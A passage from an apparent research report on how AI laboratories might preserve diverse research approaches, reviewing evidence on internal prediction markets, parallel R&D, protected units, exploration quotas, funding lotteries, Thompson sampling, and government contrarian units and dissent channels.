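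The market's 1,465 traders therefore held far fewer than 1,465 independent opinions. The same method could help a laboratory check whether its sequestered teams are separate in practice. If two teams on different floors start making similar trades on questions that depend on hidden results, someone may be sharing those results.

### A market on a classified network

From 2010, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, using points instead of money. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's prices with 41 reports by expert analysts. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", five other experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. Over 99 questions, the market's probabilities had an average error of 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the estimates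 based on the reports.

Part of that gap may come from the readers, who sometimes disagreed widely about what a report implied and whose estimates leaned toward their own opinions. The readers' own forecasts, made before they opened the reports, missed by 0.371 on average. Scored by squared error, these forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. The traders also had newer information, though the market still did better after the readers took recent events into account.

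Both sets of forecasts overstated how often events would happen. The market gave 15 events a probability of around 70%, but only 4 of them occurred. The evidence in the reports was still useful. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from a report's conclusion, and 32 of these changes made the forecast more accurate. A laboratory should therefore circulate traders' reasons as well as prices.

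This market shows that a forecasting market can operate in secret, but thousands of people with security clearances could use it. Firm X got well-calibrated prices from only 57 traders, but mostly on outside events that anyone could find data about. Neither case shows that a market would work when only a few people are allowed to know that a project exists.

### Why managers closed or ignored the markets

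The intelligence market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but its funding ran out in 2020. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one official's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. The research agency that had developed it believed that running a permanent system was outside its mandate, and no other office took over the market.

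Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the obstacles. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, a lack of interest in probabilities in 56%, and doubts about the forecasts' accuracy or ignorance of it in 48%. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use. The researchers found most of the interviewees through their contacts, so these shares may not represent the agencies as a whole.

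Google's first market, Prophit, closed in 2011. According to Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, its founders wanted to turn it into a public product, but US gambling law stood in the way and the team drifted apart. Schwarz started a second market, Gleangen, in 2020. About 15,000 employees had used it by late 2022, but few managers would put resources into it. Most managers of the supply chain forecasting teams accepted that the market would make their forecasts more accurate, but they were rewarded for forecasts that were easy to explain, adjust and fit into other systems.

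Secrecy was also an obstacle. At Waymo, the self-driving car company, an executive agreed that Schwarz's prototype would help divisions share safety figures but objected that his division's goal was to restrict such information. Google kept some topics, including advertising revenue, out of Prophit because a forecast could have given employees inside information about its stock.

### Forecasting inside AI laboratories

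In 2022 Gleangen held a contest on language models, with questions about technical milestones and about when Google would add the models to its products. Six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and surprised Google's executives. Schwarz concluded that the contest's questions were the wrong ones, because executives would have wanted forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI. Forecasts about competitors also cause less internal trouble, since no manager at the company is responsible for the outcome.

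An Anthropic employee announced in 2024 that the company had started an internal forecasting market aimed at decision-makers. Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from it, so there is no public evidence of how well such markets work in an AI laboratory today.

Public betting sites give laboratories a new reason to restrict access to internal prices. In December 2025 The Information reported that four accounts had made over $13,000 by betting on the date of an OpenAI release, which added to suspicions that employees were using private information. In May 2026, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, US authorities charged a Google engineer over bets allegedly based on confidential company data. An internal price for a model's release date would help such bettors. But if fewer people can see the price, fewer traders can correct it when it is biased.

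### How a visible price could speed convergence

None of these studies measured whether a market made teams pursue fewer approaches. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to choose at random which Google goals got a market, to see whether the market itself changed the outcome, but there were too few goals to detect a plausible effect.

The experiments on visible estimates and early information suggest that prices could reduce exploratory diversity. A price combines many people's evidence into one number that everyone sees, so an early unlucky result would reach every team, as in Zollman's complete network. Even an accurate price could do harm if every team took it as advice about what to work on. But a price can also reveal support that people would not voice in a meeting. If people assume that an approach is dead but it trades at 0.30, its remaining supporters learn that they are not alone.

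A low price can also help cause the failure it predicts. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of reaching its milestone if it keeps its staff and a 5% chance if it doesn't, and traders think there is a 40% chance that it will keep them. The price should then be 0.23 (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05). A director who reads this as a judgment of the approach's merit may take away its staff. The approach will then probably fail, which will make the low price look justified.

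### Conditional forecasts, hidden prices and early rewards

The director in this example needs a forecast conditional on funding. Traders bet on whether the approach will reach its milestone if it keeps its staff, and the organizer cancels all trades if the approach loses its staff. The price should then be near 0.50. But if traders expect the director to fund the approach only after seeing good results, they will set the price higher, because funding would be a sign that the results were good.

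People also have little reason to study an approach that will probably lose its funding, because their trades on it would be canceled. The market may therefore attract the fewest forecasts where the laboratory most needs them. Ford avoided this problem by showing every feature to a focus group, whatever its price. A laboratory could promise to fund a few approaches regardless of their prices, which would also show whether low prices were accurate.

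Hiding prices would keep forecasts more independent, as private first estimates do in Delphi. A market maker can't easily hide them, because the cost of a trade reveals the current price. The laboratory could instead collect sealed probabilities and score each one separately, but this could be more expensive if the points are worth money. With b at 100 and a starting probability of 0.50, the laboratory might owe each forecaster up to 69 points, or about 3,470 for 50 people, whereas the market maker could lose only 69 in total.

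Sealed forecasts need not be less accurate than market prices. Samotin and colleagues report that polls in which people stated probabilities directly were more accurate than the classified market. However, the project with the most accurate polls also trained its forecasters, put them in teams and gave more weight to those with good records. Hiding prices also has a drawback, because experienced traders at Google could correct the market's optimism only by seeing which prices were too high. A compromise is to collect a private probability from each person before opening the market, and to hide the price from research teams and funders until a scheduled review. If the price is hidden only from the teams, a director can still use it to end an approach early.

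Hanson's rule already rewards early minority forecasts because it scores each trader on the change they make to the previous forecast (Hanson, 2016). Suppose an unpopular approach trades at 0.10. One trader moves the price to 0.30, and another later moves it to 0.60. With b at 100, if the approach succeeds, the first trader earns 110 points (100 × ln 3) and the second earns 69 (100 × ln 2). If the approach fails, the first loses 25 points and the second loses 56.

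An extra bonus for minority forecasts could reward people for stating views they don't hold. Someone who agrees with the price of 0.10 would lose about 12 points on average by moving it to 0.30, but would gain about 10 if the laboratory tripled the reward for being right. Even without this problem, the bonus would go to the forecaster, and the team doing the unpopular work would still need a budget.

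### When the price contradicts a leader's deadline

A market on whether the main approach will meet its deadline is less likely to reduce diversity, and may protect it. If a director has promised a result by June and the market price implies a 20% chance of meeting that date, the teams working on alternatives have a strong argument for keeping their staff. The forecast also gives the organization time to change its plans, although the director can't later claim that nobody could have foreseen a delay.

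Some leaders have acted on such a warning. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and traders thought success was unlikely. A senior manager joked to staff about the unflattering forecast, and the company changed its plans and made the hire that quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management had a market closed or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects later became a well-known failure. They suggest that executives may not want a project's quality measured in advance, or may already know about the problems and not want staff to find out. A forecast of failure can also create inside information, which may force a company to restrict employees' stock trading or tell investors early.

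Traders could also suffer if a director finds out who bet against the deadline. Hiding their names offers little protection when only a few people know enough to trade. A laboratory that wants prices to reflect what traders believe would need to keep trading records from project leaders and let someone whose deadlines are not at stake decide whether to close a market.

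## The record of protected research units, exploration quotas and lotteries

Alternative approaches need staff and money, which even an accurate forecast does not provide. Organizations have tried to guarantee both by setting up protected units, reserving a share of staff time and choosing among proposals by lottery.

### The arithmetic of parallel research

The economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for funding several approaches at once in a 1961 article. The argument depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. Suppose a laboratory tries five independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is about 33% (0.8⁵), so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%.

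Suppose all five approaches depend on one premise that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 40% chance of success, and if it is false, none can work. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 46%, slightly less than with three independent approaches. Adding teams that rely on the same premise could never raise it above 50%. Moving two of the five teams to an independent premise with the same odds would raise it to 59%.

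Parallel work can also save money. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) examines Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the test reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The last column of the table adds Nelson's assumed cost of delay, $1 million for each month until completion.

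| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0m | 58.0 | $148.0m |
| Two in parallel | $88.0m | 50.8 | $138.8m |
| Three in parallel | $90.8m | 46.5 | $137.3m |
| Five in parallel | $103.9m | 42.3 | $146.2m |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80.4m | 65.7 | $146.1m |

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option in the last row, which is to test designs one at a time and stop at the first good one. This is the cheapest option if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. But the example assumes that tests are always right. If an early test made a mediocre design look good, the laboratory would stop there and never test the alternatives.

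An organization can combine running projects in parallel with running them in sequence. Scherer describes a case in which each project has a 5% chance of success and the organization wants a 95% chance of at least one success. The cheapest schedule starts with 6 projects and, as long as all of them fail, runs 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the following periods. He also found that choosing the right total number of projects mattered much more than how they were spread over time.

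Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel projects mainly for the early, cheap stages of development. The case for them is strongest when the technical advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

### Skunk Works and Xerox PARC

Lockheed's Skunk Works began in 1943, when the engineer Kelly Johnson formed a small team to build a jet fighter in secret. According to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy*, the team finished the XP-80 in 143 days, a week early, working in a rented circus tent because the company's buildings were full.

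Johnson later wrote 14 rules for such projects, listed in *Kelly Johnson's Skunk Work Rules*. The manager has almost complete control and reports to a division president or higher. The project has only 10% to 25% of the staff of a normal one. Other rules strictly limit outsiders' access, require close daily contact with the military customer, and call for rewarding good performance with pay that doesn't depend on how many people someone supervises.

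The rule on size is the most relevant to exploratory diversity. If a team a quarter of the normal size can do the job, an organization can run four competing teams with the staff of one normal team. The XP-80 team, however, used its protection to finish one design quickly rather than compare several. The fighter is also a success that the company chose to publicize, whereas Skunk Works later worked on a hydrogen-fueled spy plane that the Air Force canceled.

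Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970, across the country from its headquarters and its main copier laboratories. By 1973 researchers there had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display. Xerox never sold the Alto widely. Its commercial successor, the Star, appeared in 1981 at over $16,000 per workstation. Apple and others profited more from the ideas than Xerox did.

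PARC's laser printer fared much better. Gary Starkweather had started work on it at a Xerox laboratory in New York State, where his manager opposed the project, and he could continue only by moving to PARC. Xerox began selling a laser printer in 1977 and earned billions of dollars from the technology. Separation protected both inventions, but someone outside a protected unit still has to want what it produces. The outcomes probably differed partly because Xerox already sold large office machines that printed pages, while nobody in the product divisions needed the Alto.

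### Separate units with shared leadership

O'Reilly and Tushman, in *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), compared ways of organizing breakthrough innovation across 35 attempts by 15 business units in nine industries. They counted an attempt as a success if it produced commercial results or practical lessons that the company applied.

| Where the work took place | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
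| Existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Cross-functional teams outside the management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent units without senior support | 4 | None |
| Independent units whose leaders belonged to senior management | 15 | Over 90% |

Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the companies chose their own structures. Those that gave a new unit a place in senior management may also have had more capable leaders or believed more strongly in the project. The 35 attempts also came from only 15 business units, so they were not independent.

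Some companies changed structure partway through. Eight attempts moved to the fourth design, and seven of them improved substantially. Two of the three that moved away from it got worse. These comparisons have the advantage of holding the project constant. But companies tend to reorganize when things are going badly, and some of those projects would have recovered anyway.

In the two main cases, much else changed as well. In 1995 the newspaper *USA Today* put its online service on a separate floor, hired outsiders for it and let it operate independently. Print executives saw the service as a competitor and shared little with it. The service ran short of cash and lost staff. In 2000 the publisher kept the unit separate but replaced its leader, started daily meetings between the heads of the print, online and television operations, and tied executives' bonuses to all three. He also dismissed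 40% of his executive team.

In 1991, the president of the contact-lens maker Ciba Vision set up autonomous units for new products and chose leaders willing to challenge the status quo. He gave the breakthrough projects the entire corporate research budget, which he freed by canceling dozens of small projects on conventional lenses. Sales more than tripled in ten years, but O'Reilly and Tushman do not estimate what the canceled projects might have produced.

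### Time quotas at 3M and Google

A company can also leave people in their usual teams and give them time for exploration. Since 1948, 3M has let technical staff spend up to 15% of their working time on projects they choose. The policy's best-known result is the Post-it Note, which Art Fry began developing in 1974 with an adhesive that a colleague had discovered six years earlier. 3M allowed staff to take this time but did not set it aside for them or strictly count the hours, so it is hard to know how much they used.

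James McNerney, who became chief executive in 2001, applied Six Sigma, a method for making production more consistent, to research as well. *BusinessWeek* reported in 2007 that the share of sales from products less than five years old had fallen from a third to a quarter, and that his successor had relaxed the requirements on researchers. The decline doesn't isolate the effect of the quota, since new products take years to develop and McNerney also cut thousands of jobs.

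Google's founders told investors in 2004 that they encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit the company. In 2013 *Quartz* reported that engineers now needed a manager's approval, and that managers, whom Google judged on their teams' productivity, had little reason to give it. Some employees replied that the practice survived, but on top of a full week's work. Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive, later called it "120% time". Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of personnel, wrote in 2015 that utilization was about 10% when the company last measured it.

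In both companies, people with immediate targets controlled the reserved time. If ten engineers each take a day a week, their manager loses two people's work but must still meet the same deadline. A quota is harder to erode if the organization counts the hours and lowers the team's targets to match. Even then, ten people working one day a week on ten different ideas can start many projects but finish few large ones. A laboratory could pool part of the quota so that a few people can work full time on the most promising ideas.

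### Funding lotteries

Several research funders already use the kind of lottery that could fill part of a quota, drawing among proposals that pass a quality check.

From 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, combined jury selection with a lottery in "Experiment!", its program for risky ideas. According to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, foundation staff shortlisted 80 to 120 anonymous proposals per round, and a jury removed the scientifically unsuitable ones and picked its 15 to 20 favorites. All the suitable proposals, including the favorites, then went into a drum, from which the foundation drew as many proposals as the jury had picked.

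This made it possible to compare the jury's choices with a random sample of suitable proposals. The jury's choices had no visible advantage. In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications, and DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports similar results for patents and later careers. But the program funded only 183 projects in total, some before the draw began, so the evaluation could have missed a moderate difference in quality. Publication counts are also a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, which were the program's purpose. Smaller research fields won more grants after the draw began.

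The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, introduced a draw for its small grants in 2022. Applications have since risen from about 600 to over 1,100 per round, and roughly 60% pass the quality check. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that researchers of Asian heritage received 17% of awards under the draw, up from 11% before. The academy has extended the trial to 2028 because it can't yet judge the long-term research results.

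Much of this change came from a shift in who applied. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding* cites an analysis of earlier rounds, which found that random selection would not have changed the distribution of awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or region. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programs and found that the draw brought in about 500 more applicants a year. The number of Asian and British Asian applicants rose disproportionately.

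These results concern the diversity of people, not of approaches. The academy's chief executive said in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that more ideas that "go against the stream" were winning support, but he gave no measurements. A laboratory could still learn from the rise in applications, because researchers who expect reviewers to reject an unusual idea may never propose it, and a lottery gives them a reason to propose it.

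A lottery can also save reviewers' time. *Lottery before peer review* describes a German funder that selects proposals by lottery and then reviews only those selected, a process estimated to cost 68% less than conventional review.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that a draw among all proposals above a threshold can fund a weak proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better. Funders can reduce this problem by accepting the clearly best proposals outright and drawing lots only among those that reviewers can't reliably tell apart.

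That middle group may be large. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian study in which 59% of funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers. Only 9% of all applications would have been funded regardless of who reviewed them.

### Letting one reviewer overrule the panel

Since 2017 the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one program a vote, often called a golden ticket, that guarantees funding for a single proposal. The vote is meant to save proposals that one reviewer strongly supports but that would lose on average score because others dislike them.

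Wang tested this reasoning on 10,625 papers that a major AI conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. He asked which of them would have been cited most if the conference had accepted 10% more. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores did 6.6 percentile points better than a random draw. Choosing those where one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic, after adjusting for the average score, did 1.1 points worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

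This weakens the case for reserving places for proposals with a few strong supporters, at least if the aim is good average results. Wang acknowledges that such proposals might still be more likely to produce a rare breakthrough, which his measure, average citations, cannot settle. Reviewers with a single golden ticket might also choose more carefully than their scores suggest. In addition, Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers.

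The average score predicted citations in Wang's study, whereas the Volkswagen jury's preferences predicted nothing measurable. The Volkswagen draw included only proposals that had passed a quality check, but Wang's included all the rejected papers, even very weak ones. Wang's reviewers also judged finished papers, which are probably easier to assess than plans. A laboratory that uses lotteries should therefore remove weak proposals first and rely on the draw more for early plans than for work that already has results.

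### Thompson sampling

The funding lotteries give every eligible proposal the same chance. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, instead changes the odds as results arrive. Each approach receives effort in proportion to the current probability that it is the best one. The laboratory repeats four steps:

1. For each approach, it uses the results so far to estimate how probable every possible success rate is.
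2. It draws one success rate at random for each approach from these estimates.
3. It gives the next trial to the approach with the highest draw.
4. It updates the estimates with the result.

Suppose approach A has succeeded in two of three trials and approach B has failed its only trial. If the laboratory initially considered every success rate equally likely, its average estimate is now 60% for A and 33% for B. The researchers in Zollman's model would all choose A. But with so few trials, there is a 20% chance that B is better, so B gets 20% of the next trials. B's share drops to 11% if its next trial fails and rises to 37% if it succeeds.

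The rule therefore prevents a promising approach from being dropped after one unlucky result, but still ends support for bad ones. If A had succeeded in 20 of 30 trials and B in none of 10, B's share would be below 0.01%. Nobody has to argue for B at a meeting, and a manager who wants to stop work on B earlier has to override an explicit rule.

Thompson designed the rule for choices that people can repeat often and easily. A research team can't work effectively if its staff falls from 20% of the laboratory to 11% and rises again a month later, so a laboratory would have to adjust shares less often and set a minimum size for each team. The standard rule also assumes that success rates are fixed, but a new approach often improves as people work on it. Its early results then understate its potential, and the rule cuts its support too soon. An exploration quota could correct this by guaranteeing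 a minimum share for a set period.

The rule also aims to maximize successes during the trials. A laboratory that only wants to identify the best approach by a certain date should give more trials to the leading approach's closest rivals.

### Isolation, money and people

The histories of protected units make it hard to tell whether separation, funding or people caused their success. PARC was far from Xerox's product divisions, had generous funding and employed some of the best computer scientists of its time. Ciba Vision changed its units' separation, budgets and leaders at the same time. A laboratory that copies only the separation may get none of the benefit.

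Funding lotteries can isolate the effect of money because chance decides who receives it. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers who had qualified for a funding lottery run by the Health Research Council of New Zealand. After nearly four years, the winners had published 0.95 times as many papers as the others and received 1.06 times as many citations. The true ratio for papers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.39, so the trial rules out only a large effect in either direction.

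*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* likewise found no significant effect of UK awards on publications or citations, though award winners later obtained much more research income. This comparison is weaker evidence about cause because it adjusted statistically for differences between winners and losers rather than using a lottery. Neither study examined whether money led people to pursue different approaches.

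A laboratory could separate the effect of isolation from that of money by drawing lots among qualified teams and varying both. The invented figures in this example show the share of teams that reach a milestone.

| | Normal contact | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Normal budget | 20% | 25% |
| Extra budget | 35% | 40% |

Isolation adds 5 percentage points to the success rate here, and money adds 15. If a famous protected unit with extra money had succeeded 60% of the time, the remaining 20 points would have come from something else, such as better people, stronger support from senior managers or easier problems.

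A separate comparison is needed to measure how much of a protected unit's record comes from choosing good researchers. The unit could select twice as many recruits as it has places, then draw lots for the places. The recruits who lose the draw would return to ordinary teams and work without the unit's isolation and budget. Comparing their results with those of researchers the unit didn't select would show the effect of selection.

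The laboratory should also count how many distinct approaches survive in each group, since a unit may reach its milestones without adding any variety. Detecting a 5-point effect of isolation would take more than 2,000 teams, far more than any laboratory has. However, funders that already hold lotteries could pool their results. They could ask randomly selected winners to withhold their findings from other grantees for a year, which would test isolation without changing anyone's budget.

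## The record of contrarian units and dissent channels in government

Reserved money can keep an alternative approach going, but someone may still have to convince leaders that the main approach is wrong. Governments have set up two kinds of permanent arrangement for this. A contrarian unit is an office or team whose job is to challenge the organization's conclusions, so it mostly produces assigned dissent. A dissent channel lets employees who disagree send objections past their supervisors to senior officials, so it carries genuine dissent.

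### Israel's devil's advocate office

In October 1973, Egypt surprised Israel with an attack on Yom Kippur after Israeli military intelligence misread President Anwar Sadat's intentions. An inquiry recommended changes, and Al Majalla reports that in 1974 military intelligence created a department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. The department is nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite turned out to be true."

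Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, wrote in 2007 that the office employed experienced officers and sent its papers directly to the director of military intelligence and all major decision-makers. Its head could therefore reach national leaders without the approval of the analysts he was criticizing. But nobody had to respond to his papers, and he could not make anyone change an assessment or move troops.

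Israel also let its two other main intelligence services, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, give political leaders their own estimates. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that this variety gave way to consensus over the years. Military intelligence cut the number of officers in the devil's advocate office and lowered the rank of its commander, and by October 2023 the office had lost its relevance.

The office did issue a warning before Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on October 7, 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes four attempts by the office's head to challenge the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. He sent notes to senior military and political leaders on September 21 and 26, spoke at an annual strategy session on September 26, and repeated his argument the next day in front of the head of military intelligence. He argued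 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, mainly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations.

This account comes from a television report and a letter that the officer wrote two months after the attack, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right. The published parts of his warning also give no date, place or method of attack.

Other people had more specific information. A document that circulated in the army's Gaza Division on September 19 described a Hamas plan to raid bases and settlements and take up to 250 hostages, according to a report by Israel's public broadcaster, Kan, carried by Nordot. The army's worst case was a few dozen attackers entering at three points. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote to senior officers that the plan no longer existed only on paper. IDA, a US defense research institute, quotes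 a lieutenant colonel's response to her warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." Lawfare describes three warnings about Hamas exercises that a junior officer wrote over six months. The Conversation's *How new reports reveal Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas and other key weaknesses* cites a classified warning from border guards to the top intelligence officer in the southern command.

The devil's advocate had an argument about Hamas's motives, and the junior staff had evidence of its plans and training. It isn't publicly known whether anyone combined the two for the country's leaders. If nobody did, this was a hidden profile, and giving the devil's advocate access to the raw reports might have helped more than giving him another meeting.

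The peer-reviewed article *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard* says that Israel had no concrete warning. This is compatible with the other accounts if a "concrete" warning means one with a date. Much of what is known comes from leaks, and people who leak after a disaster often want to influence who gets blamed.

### Team B and the Soviet Union

The United States tried a temporary contrarian team of outsiders. Its intelligence agencies regularly produced a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, and by 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought these estimates understated the threat. There was some evidence for this view. The 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. The Air Force had dissented because it expected more launchers, yet it forecast only 600 to 900.

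In 1976 George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to let three groups of outside experts examine the same data as the official analysts. Two groups studied technical questions about missile accuracy and air defenses. The third, usually called Team B, wrote about Soviet objectives. The outsiders and the official analysts mostly worked separately until they had finished their first drafts, then met to argue over them.

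The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reviewed the procedure without judging whose estimates were right. It found that the technical groups had been constructive, with give-and-take between the two sides. The group on objectives had been less useful because its members all came from one part of the range of opinion, which made the outcome predictable. The group also spent much of its effort criticizing old estimates, although the advisory board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the current estimate. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and someone leaked the dispute to the press.

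Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst of Soviet forces, later compared Team B's claims with what happened. He concludes in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The mobile missile defense that Team B predicted never appeared. Team B also considered US intelligence's lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines ominous, but no such threat emerged. It described an accelerating military buildup when Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending, which they did not speed up again for nine years.

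Garthoff adds that the official estimates also generally overstated the threat. The board had noticed the underestimates of the 1960s and chosen critics who would correct them, but by 1976 the analysts were making the opposite mistake. He thinks the country needed a more imaginative "Team C". An organization that picks its contrarians in response to its last big failure may repeat the board's error. For example, a laboratory that once dropped a good approach too early might appoint critics who defend every failing project.

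Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that US analysts still have some of the bad habits Team B identified, such as looking at each weapons program in isolation. That argument supports Team B's criticism of the analysts' methods, but not its forecasts.

In a separate statement to the 1978 report, Senator Gary Hart objected that the agencies could already record disagreements in the joint estimate. The State Department's intelligence office did so in 1976, writing that Soviet leaders did not see winning a nuclear war as a practical goal. Garthoff reports that no evidence has since appeared that Soviet leaders ever believed they could win one. On this question, an ordinary written dissent by people who did the work every year was more accurate than the specially commissioned team's assessment.

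### Permanent red teams and their effect on accuracy

A red team is a group that attacks its own side's plans. Sunstein and Hastie, in *Creating contrarian teams* (2015), distinguish red teams that play the enemy in a simulation from those that build the strongest case against a proposal. They prefer either kind to a single devil's advocate, because an objection looks more credible when several people make it together.

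Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, CIA director George Tenet created the Red Cell, a small group that writes deliberately speculative papers. In one that leaked in 2010, the group considered what would happen if foreign governments came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Such papers can lead officials to consider more possibilities, but they rarely contain predictions that anyone could later score, and the CIA does not appear to have published an evaluation of them.

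The US Army tried to train critics for many staffs instead of concentrating them in one office. From 2004, its University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question assumptions and plans, in courses of up to 18 weeks. Graduates then joined the staffs of commanders whose plans they were supposed to criticize. The Army closed the school in 2021. The closure shows that such a program can lose its budget, but it doesn't show whether the training improved decisions.

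Intelligence agencies teach a set of structured techniques that includes devil's advocacy and red teaming. In a 2016 report for RAND, a policy research institute, Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce found that US agencies did not systematically check whether these techniques worked. In a small pilot review, intelligence papers that used them generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes than papers that didn't. Covering more outcomes benefits exploratory diversity, but it doesn't show that analysts correctly judged which outcomes were likely.

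One experiment, by David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018), did measure accuracy. They trained half of a group of intelligence analysts in a technique that compares several hypotheses against each piece of evidence, then had all the analysts estimate probabilities. The trained analysts were slightly less accurate than the others, while averaging several analysts' answers improved accuracy substantially. The task was artificial, and the experiment tested only one technique, which does not involve a human critic.

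Welton Chang and colleagues (2018) give a reason to expect mixed results. Many of the techniques assume that analysts err in one direction, usually toward too much confidence in the prevailing view. If an analyst is already too doubtful, a procedure that adds doubt makes the estimate worse. Team B had the same problem because its members could only push the estimate toward a larger Soviet threat.

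No published study appears to have compared the forecasts of an agency that has a contrarian unit with those of a similar agency without one. The evidence is therefore too thin to show whether such units improve accuracy.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of anger over the Vietnam War. AFSA's *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service* recounts that about 250 employees signed a statement against the US campaign in Cambodia in 1970, and that President Richard Nixon wanted to fire them. The department resisted, then created an official way for employees to object in confidence.

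The rules in the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) give a dissenter several rights:

1. Any employee who is a US citizen can send a message about foreign policy, without a supervisor's clearance. An ambassador has to transmit it promptly even if they disagree.
2. The Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the secretary of state, passes the message to the secretary and a few other senior officials.
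3. The office has to acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.
4. Supervisors may not punish the author or refer negatively to the message in a performance review. The department's inspector general investigates complaints.

The rules don't delay the disputed policy or require anyone to reconsider it. Dissenters must first have tried the normal ways of raising the issue, or been unable to use them.

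Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, count 404 messages in the department's retired files. Employees sent an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. The department had about 25,000 foreign and civil service employees in 2017, so that is roughly one message a year for every 2,800 people. Some messages have many signatures, however, and about 1,000 employees signed one in 2017 against President Donald Trump's first travel ban.

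The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) found that the dissent messages that became public had rarely changed policy. One apparent exception is a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some people credit with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement. But someone leaked that message, so public pressure may explain part of its effect. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog organization POGO, adds a 2013 message in which the diplomat David Holmes argued that the department had confusingly split responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan. An award citation credits him with prompting leaders to reassess their approach.

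Berndt, a State Department historian, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, say messages often shape policy discussions or the timing of a decision. Outsiders can't check whether they're right, because recent messages are classified.

Protection from reprisal has also been unreliable. In 1978 a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia whose messages were politically awkward. The ambassador kept his post for another three years. In the 1990s the inspector general confirmed that the US ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, had retaliated against two subordinates. She received a formal reprimand and kept her job. Two later complaints, from 2014 and 2015, were not substantiated.

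Subtler penalties are harder to prove. The foreign service dismisses officers who aren't promoted within a set time, and promotion depends on assignments that supervisors and colleagues influence. In an account published in the Foreign Service Journal (2015), an officer asked dissenters who had won awards how to write a dissent message, and one replied, "If I were you, I probably wouldn’t do it."

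Hannah Gurman argues in The Foreign Service Journal (2017) that the channel also let the department officially encourage dissent while making public protest less likely. A research laboratory could unintentionally get the same result if managers referred unhappy staff to a formal channel and then considered the matter settled.

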